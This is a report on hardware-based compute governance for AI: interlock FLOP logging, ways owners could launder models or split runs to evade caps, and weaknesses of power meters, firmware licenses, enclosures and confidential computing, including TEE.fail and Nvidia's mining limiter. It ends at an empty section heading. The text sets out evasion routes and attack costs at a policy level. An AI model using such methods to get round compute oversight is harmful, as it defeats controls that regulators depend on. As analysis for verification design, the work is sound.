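Petrie and Aarne designed a way to count a whole run on FlexHEG chips, where an interlock handles everything that enters or leaves the accelerator. It exists only on paper. Each interlock keeps a log of every source of computation that could have influenced the data on its accelerator:

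1. The owner turns each accelerator off for long enough to clear its memory, then on again.
2. The interlock generates a new session ID, a label for this period of work, and sets its own count to zero.
3. The interlock adds the accelerator's FLOP to that count as it works.
4. Whenever the accelerator sends data to another, the interlock attaches its entire log.
5. The receiving interlock adds any sources that its own log lacks. If a source appears in both logs, it keeps the higher count.

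Adding up the counts in the log gives the total computation used to produce the data. To enforce a cap, the chips would have to check this total even when merging two earlier results.

The log needs a separate count for each source to avoid counting the same work twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate counts, A's log shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which correctly add up to 3,000. In a real run, if two chips added each other's totals at every step, the count would roughly double each time and be useless within minutes.

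Each entry needs 16 bytes for the session ID and 12 for the count. For a million sources:

**1,000,000 × 28 bytes = 28 megabytes**

Petrie and Aarne round the log's size to 30 megabytes and consider it small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators exchange. That is reasonable for large exchanges, but chips also send many small messages, and a network card that sends 50 gigabytes a second would need more than half a millisecond just to send the log. They suggest that some devices could summarize the counts of whole groups, though the groups must not overlap or the double counting returns.

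A chip might also keep computing while sending a long message, which would make the attached log out of date. The interlock would therefore add an allowance for this work in advance and halt the message if the chip exceeded it. The error stays small because the receiver keeps only the highest count for each source instead of adding that source's counts together.

The log records all the work that could have contributed, often more than actually did. If a chip runs a weather simulation for a week and then joins a training run, the simulation's FLOP are added to the training run's count unless the owner restarts the chip first. Counts also spread through shared equipment. If 100,000 reference chips ran thousands of small jobs but passed data through the same few FlexHEG devices, every job could appear to have used 10²⁶ FLOP after 29 days. Honest owners would have to keep their jobs separate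 and restart chips between them.

The log can also miss work. Suppose 100 chips each try to solve a problem so that a model can learn from the solution, and only one succeeds and sends its answer on. The log then includes that chip's work but not the work of the 99 that failed. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge this gap in a footnote. It could be large, because reinforcement learning depends on huge numbers of attempts.

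### Bringing a finished model back as "data"

Every training run takes in outside data, so an owner close to the cap could save the model on an ordinary disk, restart the chips and load the model again as "external data". The log would then start from zero. Petrie and Aarne call this laundering and propose two remedies.

The first requires an auditor to vouch for the data. The interlock logs the amount of incoming data and its hash, a short fingerprint. The hash must later match one signed by an auditor who has checked, perhaps by sampling, that people produced the data. That check is getting harder. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in December 2026 that US adults could identify AI-generated images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, close to chance. Auditors would have to trace data to its source because they couldn't judge it by looking.

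The other remedy is a delay. The chips accept data only if its hash has been on record for a set time, either with an auditor or in a public blockchain, a shared ledger whose old entries are very hard to change. Nobody needs to inspect the data. A newly trained model's hash can't have been on record that long, because the hash depends on every number in the model.

Petrie and Aarne give the example of a 10²⁶ FLOP cap with a three-month delay. A model of 10²⁷ FLOP would take ten segments. They say this would require ten restarts and at least 30 months, but ten segments have only nine waits between them:

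**9 × 3 months = 27 months, plus the time spent training**

With 100,000 reference chips, each segment takes 29 days and the whole run takes about three years. A million chips would shorten it only to about 28 months. An owner with 100,000 chips could keep them in use during the waits by training four such models in rotation, so the delays would lengthen each run but waste very little computing power.

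A company racing its competitors would probably not accept a 27-month wait, because better training methods would make the early segments out of date. A state might accept the wait if it expected the cap to last ten years.

Delays also cause trouble for honest users. A chatbot can't take three months to read a question, so some data must enter unexplained. Petrie and Aarne would allow small amounts and keep a running total. The total matters because 10,000 chips each taking in a kilobyte of unexplained data per second could import a 200-gigabyte model in under six hours.

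Petrie and Aarne think a delay of seconds might be enough to stop an owner from combining simultaneous runs. That looks too optimistic now that training works with little communication. In the earlier example of forty groups of chips that synchronize every 49 minutes, a ten-second delay would slow training by about 0.3%. The delay would have to last for hours to make much difference.

The chips also can't track a model after its owner exports it. An owner could export several permitted models and average them on an ordinary processor, or continue training on older chips that keep no log. Petrie and colleagues doubt that this would improve a model more than a tenfold increase in training compute would, and suggest conservative limits on which models owners may export. They find it harder to deal with a system of separately trained models, each handling some of the questions, because the chips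 can't detect that the models belong together. Developers might have to report the purpose of each run so that a regulator could look for many similar runs happening at the same time.

### What counts as one run?

A cap on "a training run" was easier to define when nearly all the compute went into pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pretrained model. This later training used more compute than the pretraining had, so a cap on pretraining alone would have left out more than half of the total.

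A cap on a training run would have to specify whether it includes the computation used to train the model the run starts from. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* describes how Cursor took Kimi K2.5, an open model from another developer, and trained it further on code before a large round of reinforcement learning. If the cap included the original developer's FLOP, a company that started from a large open model might have little of its allowance left. If it didn't, any company could build on such a model without those FLOP counting toward its cap. Including them would also require someone to estimate the figure, because an open model trained on ordinary chips has no log.

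Ansari lists four known loopholes in compute thresholds. A developer can fine-tune a finished model, transfer abilities from a stronger model to a new one, enlarge a model after training a small version, or use more compute when the model answers questions. FlexHEG's log would cover fine-tuning and enlargement, because the count stays with the model. The usual way to transfer abilities is distillation, in which a new model learns from a stronger model's answers. The log would cover distillation only if the answers never left the FlexHEG chips.

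Distillation needs little data. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. At five kilobytes each, those exchanges would total about 65 gigabytes of text, and the text would not show how many FLOP were used to train Claude.

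Denain and Wu also estimated what share of three companies' research spending on compute went into the final training runs of released models. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, another Chinese developer. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, so final runs probably made up a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending. The estimates have wide margins of error.

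No chip could trace most of the experiments to the final model. They affect it through what the engineers learn, which the engineers apply to the run by typing a few settings into a file.

The count depends heavily on how a training run is defined. In a hypothetical example, a developer uses 4×10²⁵ FLOP to pretrain a model and 5×10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. An older model, which took 5×10²⁵ FLOP to train, uses another 2×10²⁵ to write some of the new model's training data.

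| What the cap includes | Total FLOP | Within a 10²⁶ cap? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4×10²⁵ | yes |
| Pretraining and reinforcement learning | 9×10²⁵ | yes |
| The above and writing the synthetic data | 1.1×10²⁶ | no |
| The above and training the older model | 1.6×10²⁶ | no |
| All research, if pretraining and reinforcement learning were a tenth of it | 9×10²⁶ | no |

FlexHEG's log would record 1.6×10²⁶ FLOP, because it counts the computation used to train the older model towards any model trained on its text. Each generation would therefore have less room under the cap. If each new model learned from the previous one's output and added 3×10²⁵ FLOP, the fourth would exceed the cap even though no single project was large. Regulators could let old contributions expire, but then a developer could keep earlier computation out of the count by waiting, as with the delay for external data.

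It is also hard to decide whether the cap should cover inference, the use of a finished model. Reinforcement learning consists largely of a model producing attempts, which is the same computation as answering users. A developer could disguise those attempts as answers to users if the cap exempted all inference, but a popular chatbot would use up its allowance by answering questions if the cap included it. The log provides a sensible solution, since an attempt counts towards the model only if its text goes back into training. This works only if the laundering checks catch text that leaves the chips and returns as ordinary data.

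A cap that leaves out inference also misses a growing source of ability. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents (models that carry out long tasks) grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times. In an analysis of inference costs, Epoch AI argued that when a model can solve a task at all, more inference often seems to improve its results more efficiently than more reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning can also enable a model to solve tasks that no amount of inference would have solved, so a per-run cap would still restrict something that inference can't fully replace.

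### Which meter is hardest to deceive?

The simplest meter is already in commercial chips. The H100 has performance counters for FLOP, instructions, memory accesses and power, but Nvidia designed them for debugging. Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner determined to cheat, who can access them through the firmware.

If future hardware protected such readings, they could at least help to show which chips were training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier that uses nine standard readings, taken once a second. It distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine GPU models. When training was disguised in ways new to the classifier, accuracy fell to 43–87% in the hardest cases. The classifier also labelled about 3% of other work as training. That rate is tolerable for choosing where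 to inspect but too high for stopping chips automatically, because about 30 of every 1,000 chips that were only serving users would be stopped by mistake. The classifier also does not identify which model a chip is training or measure how many FLOP the training uses.

License budgets are harder to cheat because the chip enforces them itself, but an owner can do a large run without exceeding them. If 100,000 chips each have a budget of 10²¹ FLOP, the owner can do a hundred runs of 10²⁴ FLOP or one of 10²⁶. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* acknowledges that owners could evade caps on individual chips by splitting a job, and suggests adding cluster limits or central license servers. With budgets alone, an authority could rule out a run above 10²⁴ FLOP only by limiting the owner's total computation to that amount, which the 100,000 reference chips would use up in seven hours.

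Of these methods, only interlock counting connects the work of different chips to a particular model. But the interlock still has to measure how much computation its own accelerator has done. Petrie and Aarne suggest using performance counters, the code sent to the chip, or the chip's power use. Counters again raise the problem of false readings. Power use is harder to fake but a poor guide to the number of operations.

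Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how poor on Nvidia A100s. They assumed a perfect power meter outside the chip and an owner who was trying to hide extra work. A 16-bit operation cost between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers involved. A hidden 8-bit operation could cost as little as 0.51. An owner could do the declared work cheaply, let the inspector assume that it was expensive, and spend the difference:

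**(2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 2.1 hidden operations for each declared one**

The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Given both constraints, Kimpson and colleagues calculated that in the worst case a power meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's full 16-bit capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because the A100 does 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. This upper limit is cautious, but a schedule they constructed hid work equal to at least 0.41 times that capacity. The strictest extra checks, including re-running the declared work, lowered the upper limit to 0.059.

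If the same fractions held for 10,000 reference chips over 29 days, 2.9×10²⁵ operations could be hidden in the worst case. Even under the strictest checks, 1.5×10²⁴ could stay hidden, so power readings couldn't enforce a cap of 10²⁴ on a cluster of that size. The hidden operations in this example use whole numbers, so a cap that counted only floating-point operations would miss them. The 2023 US executive order avoided this problem by counting both.

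| Method | What it measures | Easiest way to deceive it | Could it cap one run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing performance counters | activity on one chip | report false readings | no |
| License budgets | total work of one chip | split the run among many chips | no, only the owner's total |
| Power meter outside the chip | energy used | do the declared work more cheaply than the inspector assumes | no |
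| Interlock counting | work behind each piece of data | bring earlier results back as outside data | yes, if the local counts and data checks are sound |

An owner could also account for all the chips after the fact. Petrie and colleagues describe combining signed receipts to show that known jobs used up a data center's whole capacity, which would leave no room for a forbidden run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this a non-trivial argument for most ways of classifying workloads. The margin for error is small. If 100,000 reference chips ran for 90 days and the owner couldn't explain 5% of their time, the unexplained time would be enough for 1.6×10²⁵ FLOP. To rule out a hidden year-long run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the owner would have to explain all but about 80 chips, or 99.92% of the total. The explanations must also be believable. *Verifying International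 Agreements on AI* gives the example of a big AI company that claims to have used $1 billion of compute on weather simulations.

Ansari suggests using existing counters for domestic rules, where cloud companies cooperate, and enclosed guarantee processors for treaties. But distributed counting has a weakness that license budgets don't. An owner who breaks the license check on one chip gains the use of only that chip, but with one broken interlock, the owner could send a whole cluster's work through it and attach an empty log, so every other chip would accept the model as new.

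## Could the owner of a chip break the lock?

The number of chips an attacker has to break depends on what the chips protect. Breaking one interlock could hide a whole cluster's work, and opening one device could be enough to steal a model. A license scheme is harder to defeat because every chip checks its own license and a large training run needs thousands of chips. Petrie's 2025 design, which spreads the license check over thousands of small security blocks on each chip, therefore aims to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more.

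### Who would try?

O'Gara and colleagues classify attackers by how much they would spend and how much they fear discovery. A company under domestic regulation would usually fear discovery greatly. Petrie and Aarne expect such a company to tell only a few trusted employees, in case one reports it. It might tamper with a few chips and declare them lost, or buy knowledge of a firmware flaw that it could later pass off as an accident. But fear of whistleblowers doesn't always keep these groups small. Dozens of Volkswagen employees took part in altering cars to cheat emissions tests.

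Petrie worries mainly about a secret project with a billion dollars and expert hardware engineers. It could spend $100,000, several times the price of an H100, to unlock each of 10,000 chips. A group with that much money would probably rather buy chips without a lock, if anyone sold them. Rohlf makes the same point about export controls, arguing that an adversary will get computing power in the easiest way available unless every sufficiently fast chip has the lock.

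A state could attack the lock secretly or openly. Petrie and Aarne imagine hundreds of specialists working on a secret attack. The state might also have helped design the chip and left a weakness only it knew about. A state that openly breaks a treaty could assign thousands of engineers to the problem and unlock chips on something like a production line.

### The cost of the second chip

Rohlf argues that a lock is worth having only if the cost of defeating it rises at least in proportion to the number of chips. A programming error in the license check fails this test because an attacker who finds it can unlock every chip that runs the same firmware at almost no further cost. If each chip instead holds a unique key that an attacker can extract only with custom hardware, the attacker has to start again with every chip.

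With invented but plausible prices, the difference looks like this:

| Chips unlocked | Firmware flaw ($50 million to find, $10 per chip to use) | Physical attack ($50 million to develop, $20,000 per chip) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $5,010 per chip | $25,000 per chip |
| 1,000,000 | $60 per chip | $20,050 per chip |

For a million chips, the physical attack costs about $20 billion in total and the firmware flaw $60 million.

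An owner who finds a flaw in the firmware could use it to disable the license check, which is a strong objection to licensing through firmware. The manufacturer can fix the flaw, but the owner has the chip and can refuse the fix once the chip stops checking its license. AI models that search code for errors would probably cut the cost of this attack more than that of any other, because it needs no laboratory. Chipmakers can run the same searches before they release the firmware, but a single serious flaw that they miss is enough for an attacker.

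The objection is weaker against a lock built into the silicon, though Rohlf still thinks a state that can obtain many chips would usually break the lock.

### Five kinds of attack

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Does one success open other chips? | Main defense proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in firmware or logic | Skilled programmers, little equipment | Yes, almost free | Simple fixed circuits and several kinds of security block |
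| Induced faults, using voltage or lasers | Hardware skills and modest to expensive equipment | Only in part, because each chip needs handling | Thousands of separate checks, random timing and fault detectors |
| Circuit editing | A specialist laboratory | No | Very small circuits, mixed with ones the chip needs |
| Side channels, such as power use or radio emissions | Measuring equipment and expertise | Only if chips share a secret | No secret on the chip, or a different one in every block |
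| Changes in the supply chain | Access to the designer or factory | Yes, on every chip with the change | Design audits and detailed images of sample chips |

The defenses in the table come from Petrie's design. Nobody has built a chip with these security blocks, so no attacker has tested them. Some of the techniques are common in smart cards and other small devices, but O'Gara and colleagues found that existing protections against tampering had not been extensively tested on high-performance AI chips.

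Circuit editing shows the design at its best. The equipment can cut or join individual connections, but the features on the newest chips are smaller than most common editing tools can resolve. The number of edits is also a serious obstacle. If an attacker had to alter 10,000 blocks and each edit took ten minutes, one machine would need 69 days per chip. Each edit also risks ruining the useful circuits beside it. Even if 99.9% of edits succeeded, the chance of finishing a chip without an error would be:

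**0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.005%**

That is about one chip in 22,000. Even if 99.99% of edits succeeded, the attacker would still ruin nearly two chips in three.

Induced faults are harder to assess. Petrie and Aarne say the most common physical attack on secure boot is a brief voltage disturbance, which can make an unprotected chip accept firmware with an invalid signature. Petrie argues that such attacks are unreliable, and that nobody could make thousands of separate checks fail together. But the blocks on a chip share a power supply, so their failures may not be independent, and only tests on physical chips could show whether they are.

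Copying one circuit 10,000 times also copies its mistakes, so a logical error in one block would let an attacker open every block of that kind on every chip. This is the cheap, general attack that Rohlf describes, and the manufacturer couldn't fix the error with an update. Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block that use different cryptography.

Side channels matter less for the license, because a block that checks public-key signatures holds no secret. They matter a great deal for a chip that has to identify itself to other chips or sign reports about its work, since both tasks need a private key. O'Gara and colleagues add that side-channel techniques keep improving and that electron microscopes and circuit-editing machines are getting cheaper.

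### Sealing the chip in

A secure enclosure keeps the attacker's tools away from the hardware. Ansari contrasts this with Petrie's blocks, which are exposed across the chip's surface but have no single point of failure. FlexHEG's separate guarantee processor, which checks the accelerator's work, is easier to protect physically, but an attacker who gets through that protection defeats the whole safeguard at once.

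A *tamper-evident* enclosure lets an inspector notice an intrusion quickly and cheaply, but doesn't prevent it. Seals and cameras can provide the evidence, and most data centers already have cameras. A *tamper-responsive* enclosure erases its keys or destroys the chip when its sensors detect an attack. Its walls might contain a fine mesh of wire whose electrical properties change when someone drills through it, and other sensors could detect radiation, lasers or sudden changes in temperature. It needs a battery, because otherwise an attacker could unplug it first.

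Petrie and Aarne suggest destroying a chip by sending an excessive voltage through it from charged capacitors, which would be fairly simple to add to existing hardware. Circuits could also contain thousands of antifuses that permanently disable the chip when they close, but a designer would have to include them from the start. A third option is nanothermite, a reactive material that burns intensely when a small electrical pulse ignites it. Any destructive response makes false alarms expensive. If one enclosure in 1,000 raised a false alarm each year, a company with 100,000 individually enclosed chips would lose 100 working chips a year.

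In a third type of enclosure, the secret comes from the enclosure itself. No two enclosures are exactly alike, and a *physical unclonable function* turns their tiny differences into a cryptographic key. Opening the enclosure changes these differences and destroys the key, even when the power is off. But generating the key can take seconds, while an active sensor responds in milliseconds, so Petrie and Aarne would use both.

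Destroying a key disables the chip only if the chip can't run without the data that the key unlocks, which might be its firmware. If many chips use the same firmware, an attacker needs just one readable copy, which a single dishonest employee of the manufacturer could supply. The attacker would still have to break into each chip's enclosure, but could then use the same copy to run every chip whose key was destroyed.

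### A box around 1,200 watts

For decades, sealed enclosures have protected small devices that produce little heat. An Nvidia B200 produces up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape through or around the security barrier.

If the barrier lies between the chip and its cooler, it has to be very thin and conduct heat very well. Suppose the chip's surface measures 16 square centimeters and the barrier is a tenth of a millimeter of ordinary plastic, which conducts 0.2 watts per meter per degree. The temperature difference across it would be:

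**1,200 × 0.0001 ÷ (0.2 × 0.0016) = 375 °C**

The chip would fail long before that. A material that conducted heat 50 times better would reduce the temperature difference to 7.5 °C, but it would also have to contain working sensors.

The barrier could instead surround both the chip and the cooler. Air cooling would then require holes in the barrier. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling them with metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path, and using radio waves inside the enclosure to check that nobody has disturbed it. With liquid cooling, the coolant could circulate inside the enclosure and pass its heat through the wall to a second circuit. O'Gara and colleagues list heat among the problems that still need substantial work.

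Larger enclosures are easier to design but harder to maintain. At the fault rate of Meta's Llama training run, a sealed rack of 72 chips would have a hardware fault about every 38 days. Some faults need no repair, and the maker could include spare chips, but technicians couldn't open the rack without triggering its defenses. An attacker would also gain 72 chips by opening one enclosure.

### The highest commercial rating

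FIPS 140 is a US government standard for devices that store cryptographic keys, and level 4 is its highest rating. A level 4 device must detect attempts to break in from any direction, erase its secrets in response, and protect them against abnormal voltages and temperatures. Petrie and Aarne counted four such devices in April 2025, from IBM and a company called Private Machines, and knew of no public break of any of them.

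In 2001, researchers at Cambridge extracted a key from an older IBM device through a flaw in its software, without opening the case. A strong enclosure doesn't protect a key that an attacker can extract through the software.

The rating also covers less than a license scheme needs. A bank buys such a device to protect its own keys, and doesn't mind if an attack destroys them. With a licensed chip, the owner is the attacker and can practice on spare chips. Petrie and Aarne concede that state attackers can probably defeat the best enclosures available today. They could not estimate the cost of defeating each additional device, which Rohlf's test depends on.

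### What a $1,000 attack did to server security

Confidential computing is the closest thing to these designs in wide commercial use. It encrypts a program's data in memory and produces signed reports, so that customers can trust a machine in someone else's building. In 2025, three attacks defeated it with little physical access, each using an interposer, a small device that sits between a server's processor and its memory.

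| Attack | What it defeated | Equipment | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX, including the keys that sign reports | up to about $1,000 | Intel: outside the protection it offers |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV | under €50 | Intel: the same, with an extra protection on newer chips |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP | under $1,000 | Intel and AMD: outside the protection they offer |

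Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV and SEV-SNP are versions of the same technology. The cost figure for the Battering RAM device comes from KU Leuven, the Belgian university where part of the team works. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) gives a range of $50–$1,000 for the equipment used in Battering RAM and WireTap.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended the attack to the newer memory in current servers. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000, but they built theirs from secondhand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons. They used it to extract a signing key from a fully updated Intel machine, and with that key they could sign false reports for programs running with no protection.

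They also ran GPU workloads outside the protected environment while passing Nvidia's checks, and presented an Nvidia report from a different computer as their own. The attack broke the security of the host processor, on which Nvidia's system relies, rather than the GPU's own encryption. Before TEE.fail appeared, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, promised that Nvidia's system would stop interposers from leaking data but excluded "sophisticated physical attacks". It is hard to apply that exclusion to TEE.fail, which uses a device that hobbyists can build for under $1,000.

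Intel and AMD did not dispute the results. Intel (2025) declined to issue a formal vulnerability notice for WireTap and Battering RAM, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) did not change that position. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations, and gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* about an attack reported by a group that included KU Leuven researchers.

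Fixing the flaw behind these attacks would require new hardware. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), TEE.fail and Battering RAM both work because the processor encrypts identical data at the same memory address the same way every time, which lets an observer recognize repeats. Intel's older system for personal computers varied the encryption with every write and resisted such attacks. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up that protection so that servers could encrypt up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

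Some 2026 attacks needed only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one that extracted the secret from which one generation of AMD server processors derives its signing keys. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports another, called Fabricked, that could read and change protected memory and forge the signed reports, with a 100% success rate.

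Manufacturers can fix some firmware flaws. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 for a flaw in its security processor, even though an attacker needed physical access and AMD considered the attack out of scope.

Stolen signing keys do not directly threaten a license check that holds only a public key, but they do threaten most of the system around it. An owner with these keys could sign false reports that the chips had used up their old licenses, or give a chip the identity of one approved for a cluster. The private model tests that Petrie and colleagues proposed would also be at risk if they relied on these processors.

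Another attack targets the one-way counters that block old firmware and can also record used licenses. *Hello Again* (2026) found flaws in how Intel and AMD systems use such counters in a separate memory chip. The AMD flaw exposed systems to attack even when the memory chip had no known weakness. An accelerator that kept its counter inside the main chip would avoid these flaws.

Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes how an attacker could use software to disturb a consumer Nvidia card's memory and gain full control of the host computer. The owner of a licensed chip already has that control, so this doesn't break a license, but it does suggest that a usage allowance shouldn't be stored in ordinary GPU memory. Outsiders may also have trouble finding the remaining weaknesses, because Nvidia's confidential computing has proprietary components and undocumented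 functions, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) point out.

After TEE.fail, some services began to accept only processors known to be in secure buildings. That works when the attacker is an outsider, and *TEE Anchor* notes that guarded data centers resist physical attacks better. Under a license scheme, the attacker would be the chip's owner, who also employs the guards, so the authority would need its own cameras, seals or inspectors on the site.

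### Is it enough to notice?

Ansari argues that AI governance hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering is likely to be detected. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies the same standard to nuclear material. Its inspectors use seals, cameras and visits to make diversion likely to be detected, without making it physically impossible.

This argument is persuasive when the owner is a company, or a state that wants to appear to keep its promises. Someone may be able to defeat one seal, and Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that some Cold War seals were apparently breakable. But defeating the seals on thousands of chips, on camera and without any employee revealing it, is much harder. Their historical example is weaker. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as an agreement that made cheating harder through surprise inspections, but the convention has no inspection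 system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons program for years after joining it.

Detecting unlocked chips quickly enough is a greater difficulty. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of material that can go straight into a nuclear weapon within about a month. That could be too late for chips, because 100,000 unlocked reference chips can finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. The authority also couldn't stop them by refusing their next licenses, because unlocked chips would no longer check for a license. Enclosures that regularly signaled that they were intact would shorten the delay, but someone would still have to visit when a signal stopped, and the owner could say a cable had broken.

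Petrie and Aarne accept tamper evidence for verification, where the aim is to prove what a chip has done. They consider it insufficient for promises about future use, because an owner who no longer cares about being caught can open the enclosure in front of the inspectors. A lock can at most delay such an owner.

The delay can still be valuable if each chip takes effort to unlock. Suppose a state with a million locked reference chips renounces a treaty and learns to unlock 1,000 a day. If each chip joins the same training run once unlocked, the run reaches 10²⁶ FLOP after about 76 days, which gives other governments time to respond. The run would take only 2.9 days if a flaw let the state unlock all million chips at once and it had a network able to connect them.

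## How have earlier firmware limits on commercial chips held up?

No one has yet built a licensed AI chip, but chipmakers have limited other products that their customers own, and some customers have spent years trying to remove the limits. The closest precedent is Lite Hash Rate, which Nvidia used in 2021 and 2022 to slow cryptocurrency mining on its gaming cards. It resembles the more ambitious designs for AI chips because it had to recognize one kind of work and slow it while everything else ran at full speed.

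### Lite Hash Rate

Early in 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying up gaming cards, mostly to mine Ethereum. Mining repeats a calculation called hashing, and a card's *hash rate* is the number of hashes it computes per second. In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Nvidia promised that the drivers for the RTX 3060, a new card that went on sale on 25 February, would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by about 50%. Nvidia announced separate mining processors at the same time, so it also had a commercial reason to make gaming cards unattractive to miners.

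Nvidia said that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware would stop users from removing its cryptocurrency mining limiter, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*. The card relied on Nvidia's signatures to reject altered drivers and firmware, much as a firmware license would.

Nobody had to break those signatures, because Nvidia itself released a driver, version 470.05, without the complete limiting code less than three weeks after the launch. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, explained why the company couldn't undo the mistake. Cards accepted the driver because its signature was genuine. The driver had no expiry date, and copies were already circulating when Nvidia withdrew it. The damage was limited because some other checks still worked and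 the driver ran on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux.

Nvidia's fix for its mining limit covered only new cards. HotHardware's *Gigabyte GeForce RTX 3060 Lite Hash Rate Cards Bring Relief* quotes release notes saying that cards shipped from mid-May required a later driver. Owners of earlier cards could keep using the faulty driver. Rollback protection wouldn't have helped with those cards, because miners had no reason to install an update that would block the old driver. An expiring license might have helped if the faulty driver still checked it.

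In May 2021, Wuebbling, in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, announced that Nvidia would extend the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. Cards that customers already owned stayed at full speed. Over the following year, the makers of mining software recovered most of the lost performance:

| Date | What changed | Ethereum mining speed, compared with an unlimited card |
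|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Nvidia launches the RTX 3060 with the limit | about 50% |
| March 2021 | Nvidia releases the faulty driver | up to 100%, on the RTX 3060 in some setups |
| August 2021 | The mining program NBMiner adds a partial workaround | up to 70% |
| October 2021 | The mining program T-Rex can mine two currencies at once | about 70%, with the rest of the card mining something else |
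| May 2022 | NiceHash, a mining company, releases a full unlock | 100% on the first two versions of the limit |
| Soon afterwards | NiceHash partly unlocks the third version | 90% |
| October 2022 | Nvidia removes the limit | 100% |

The August workaround ran on both Windows and Linux with Nvidia's latest drivers. Liu reported in *NBMiner Partially Cracks Nvidia Anti-Mining Limiter* that the developer recommended 68% as the most stable setting. On an RTX 3060 Ti, the workaround raised the hash rate from about 30 million hashes per second to as much as 41 million.

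*Nvidia LHR swerved by software with 'dual mining option'* (Tyson, 2021) describes how the T-Rex mining software let owners use a card's full capacity by splitting it 70/30 between two currencies. The limiter targeted Ethereum, so the rest of the card could mine a currency that it didn't restrict. An AI chip that slowed only training would have a similar weakness, since its owner could use the idle time to answer users or generate synthetic data.

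Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, had said that miners would not fully unlock the cards, according to ForkLog's *Nvidia rules out full unlock of LHR GPUs for Ethereum mining*. NiceHash announced a full unlock on 7 May 2022, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). The first limited card had gone on sale a little over 14 months earlier. NiceHash kept its method secret, presumably to make it harder for Nvidia to respond, according to Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock*. A partial unlock of the third version of the limit, which Nvidia had introduced on two cards that year, followed soon after the full unlock, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* (2022).

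The limit became pointless on 15 September 2022, when Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining. About a month later, Nvidia dropped the limit in driver 522.25. Nvidia didn't mention the change in the release notes, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) confirmed the removal with a test in which an RTX 3080 Ti mined a closely related currency. The rate rose from 75 million to 103 million hashes per second. The old rate was already 73% of the new one, perhaps because the mining program included a workaround for the limit.

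A rough calculation shows how much the limit achieved. Someone who bought a limited card in late May 2021 had about 12 weeks at 50%, 37 weeks at 70% and 19 weeks at full speed before Ethereum mining ended:

**(12 × 50% + 37 × 70% + 19 × 100%) ÷ 68 ≈ 75%**

The limit reduced a well-informed miner's Ethereum output by about a quarter, and the loss of income was smaller if the miner also used the dual-mining option. The same slowdown would lengthen a 29-day training run to 39 days.

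Mining was still profitable at half speed. Smith estimated that an unlimited RTX 3060 earned about $5 a day, so at its list price of $329 the card would pay for itself in 66 days. At half the earnings, that would take 132 days, or somewhat longer after electricity costs. Still, the limit may have deterred some buyers while it worked. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's mining limiter hacked* relayed a report from a Russian hardware site that RTX 3060 cards disappeared from shops and prices rose after the August workaround. This is weak evidence because it comes from one country during a general shortage.

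### Other limits on gaming cards

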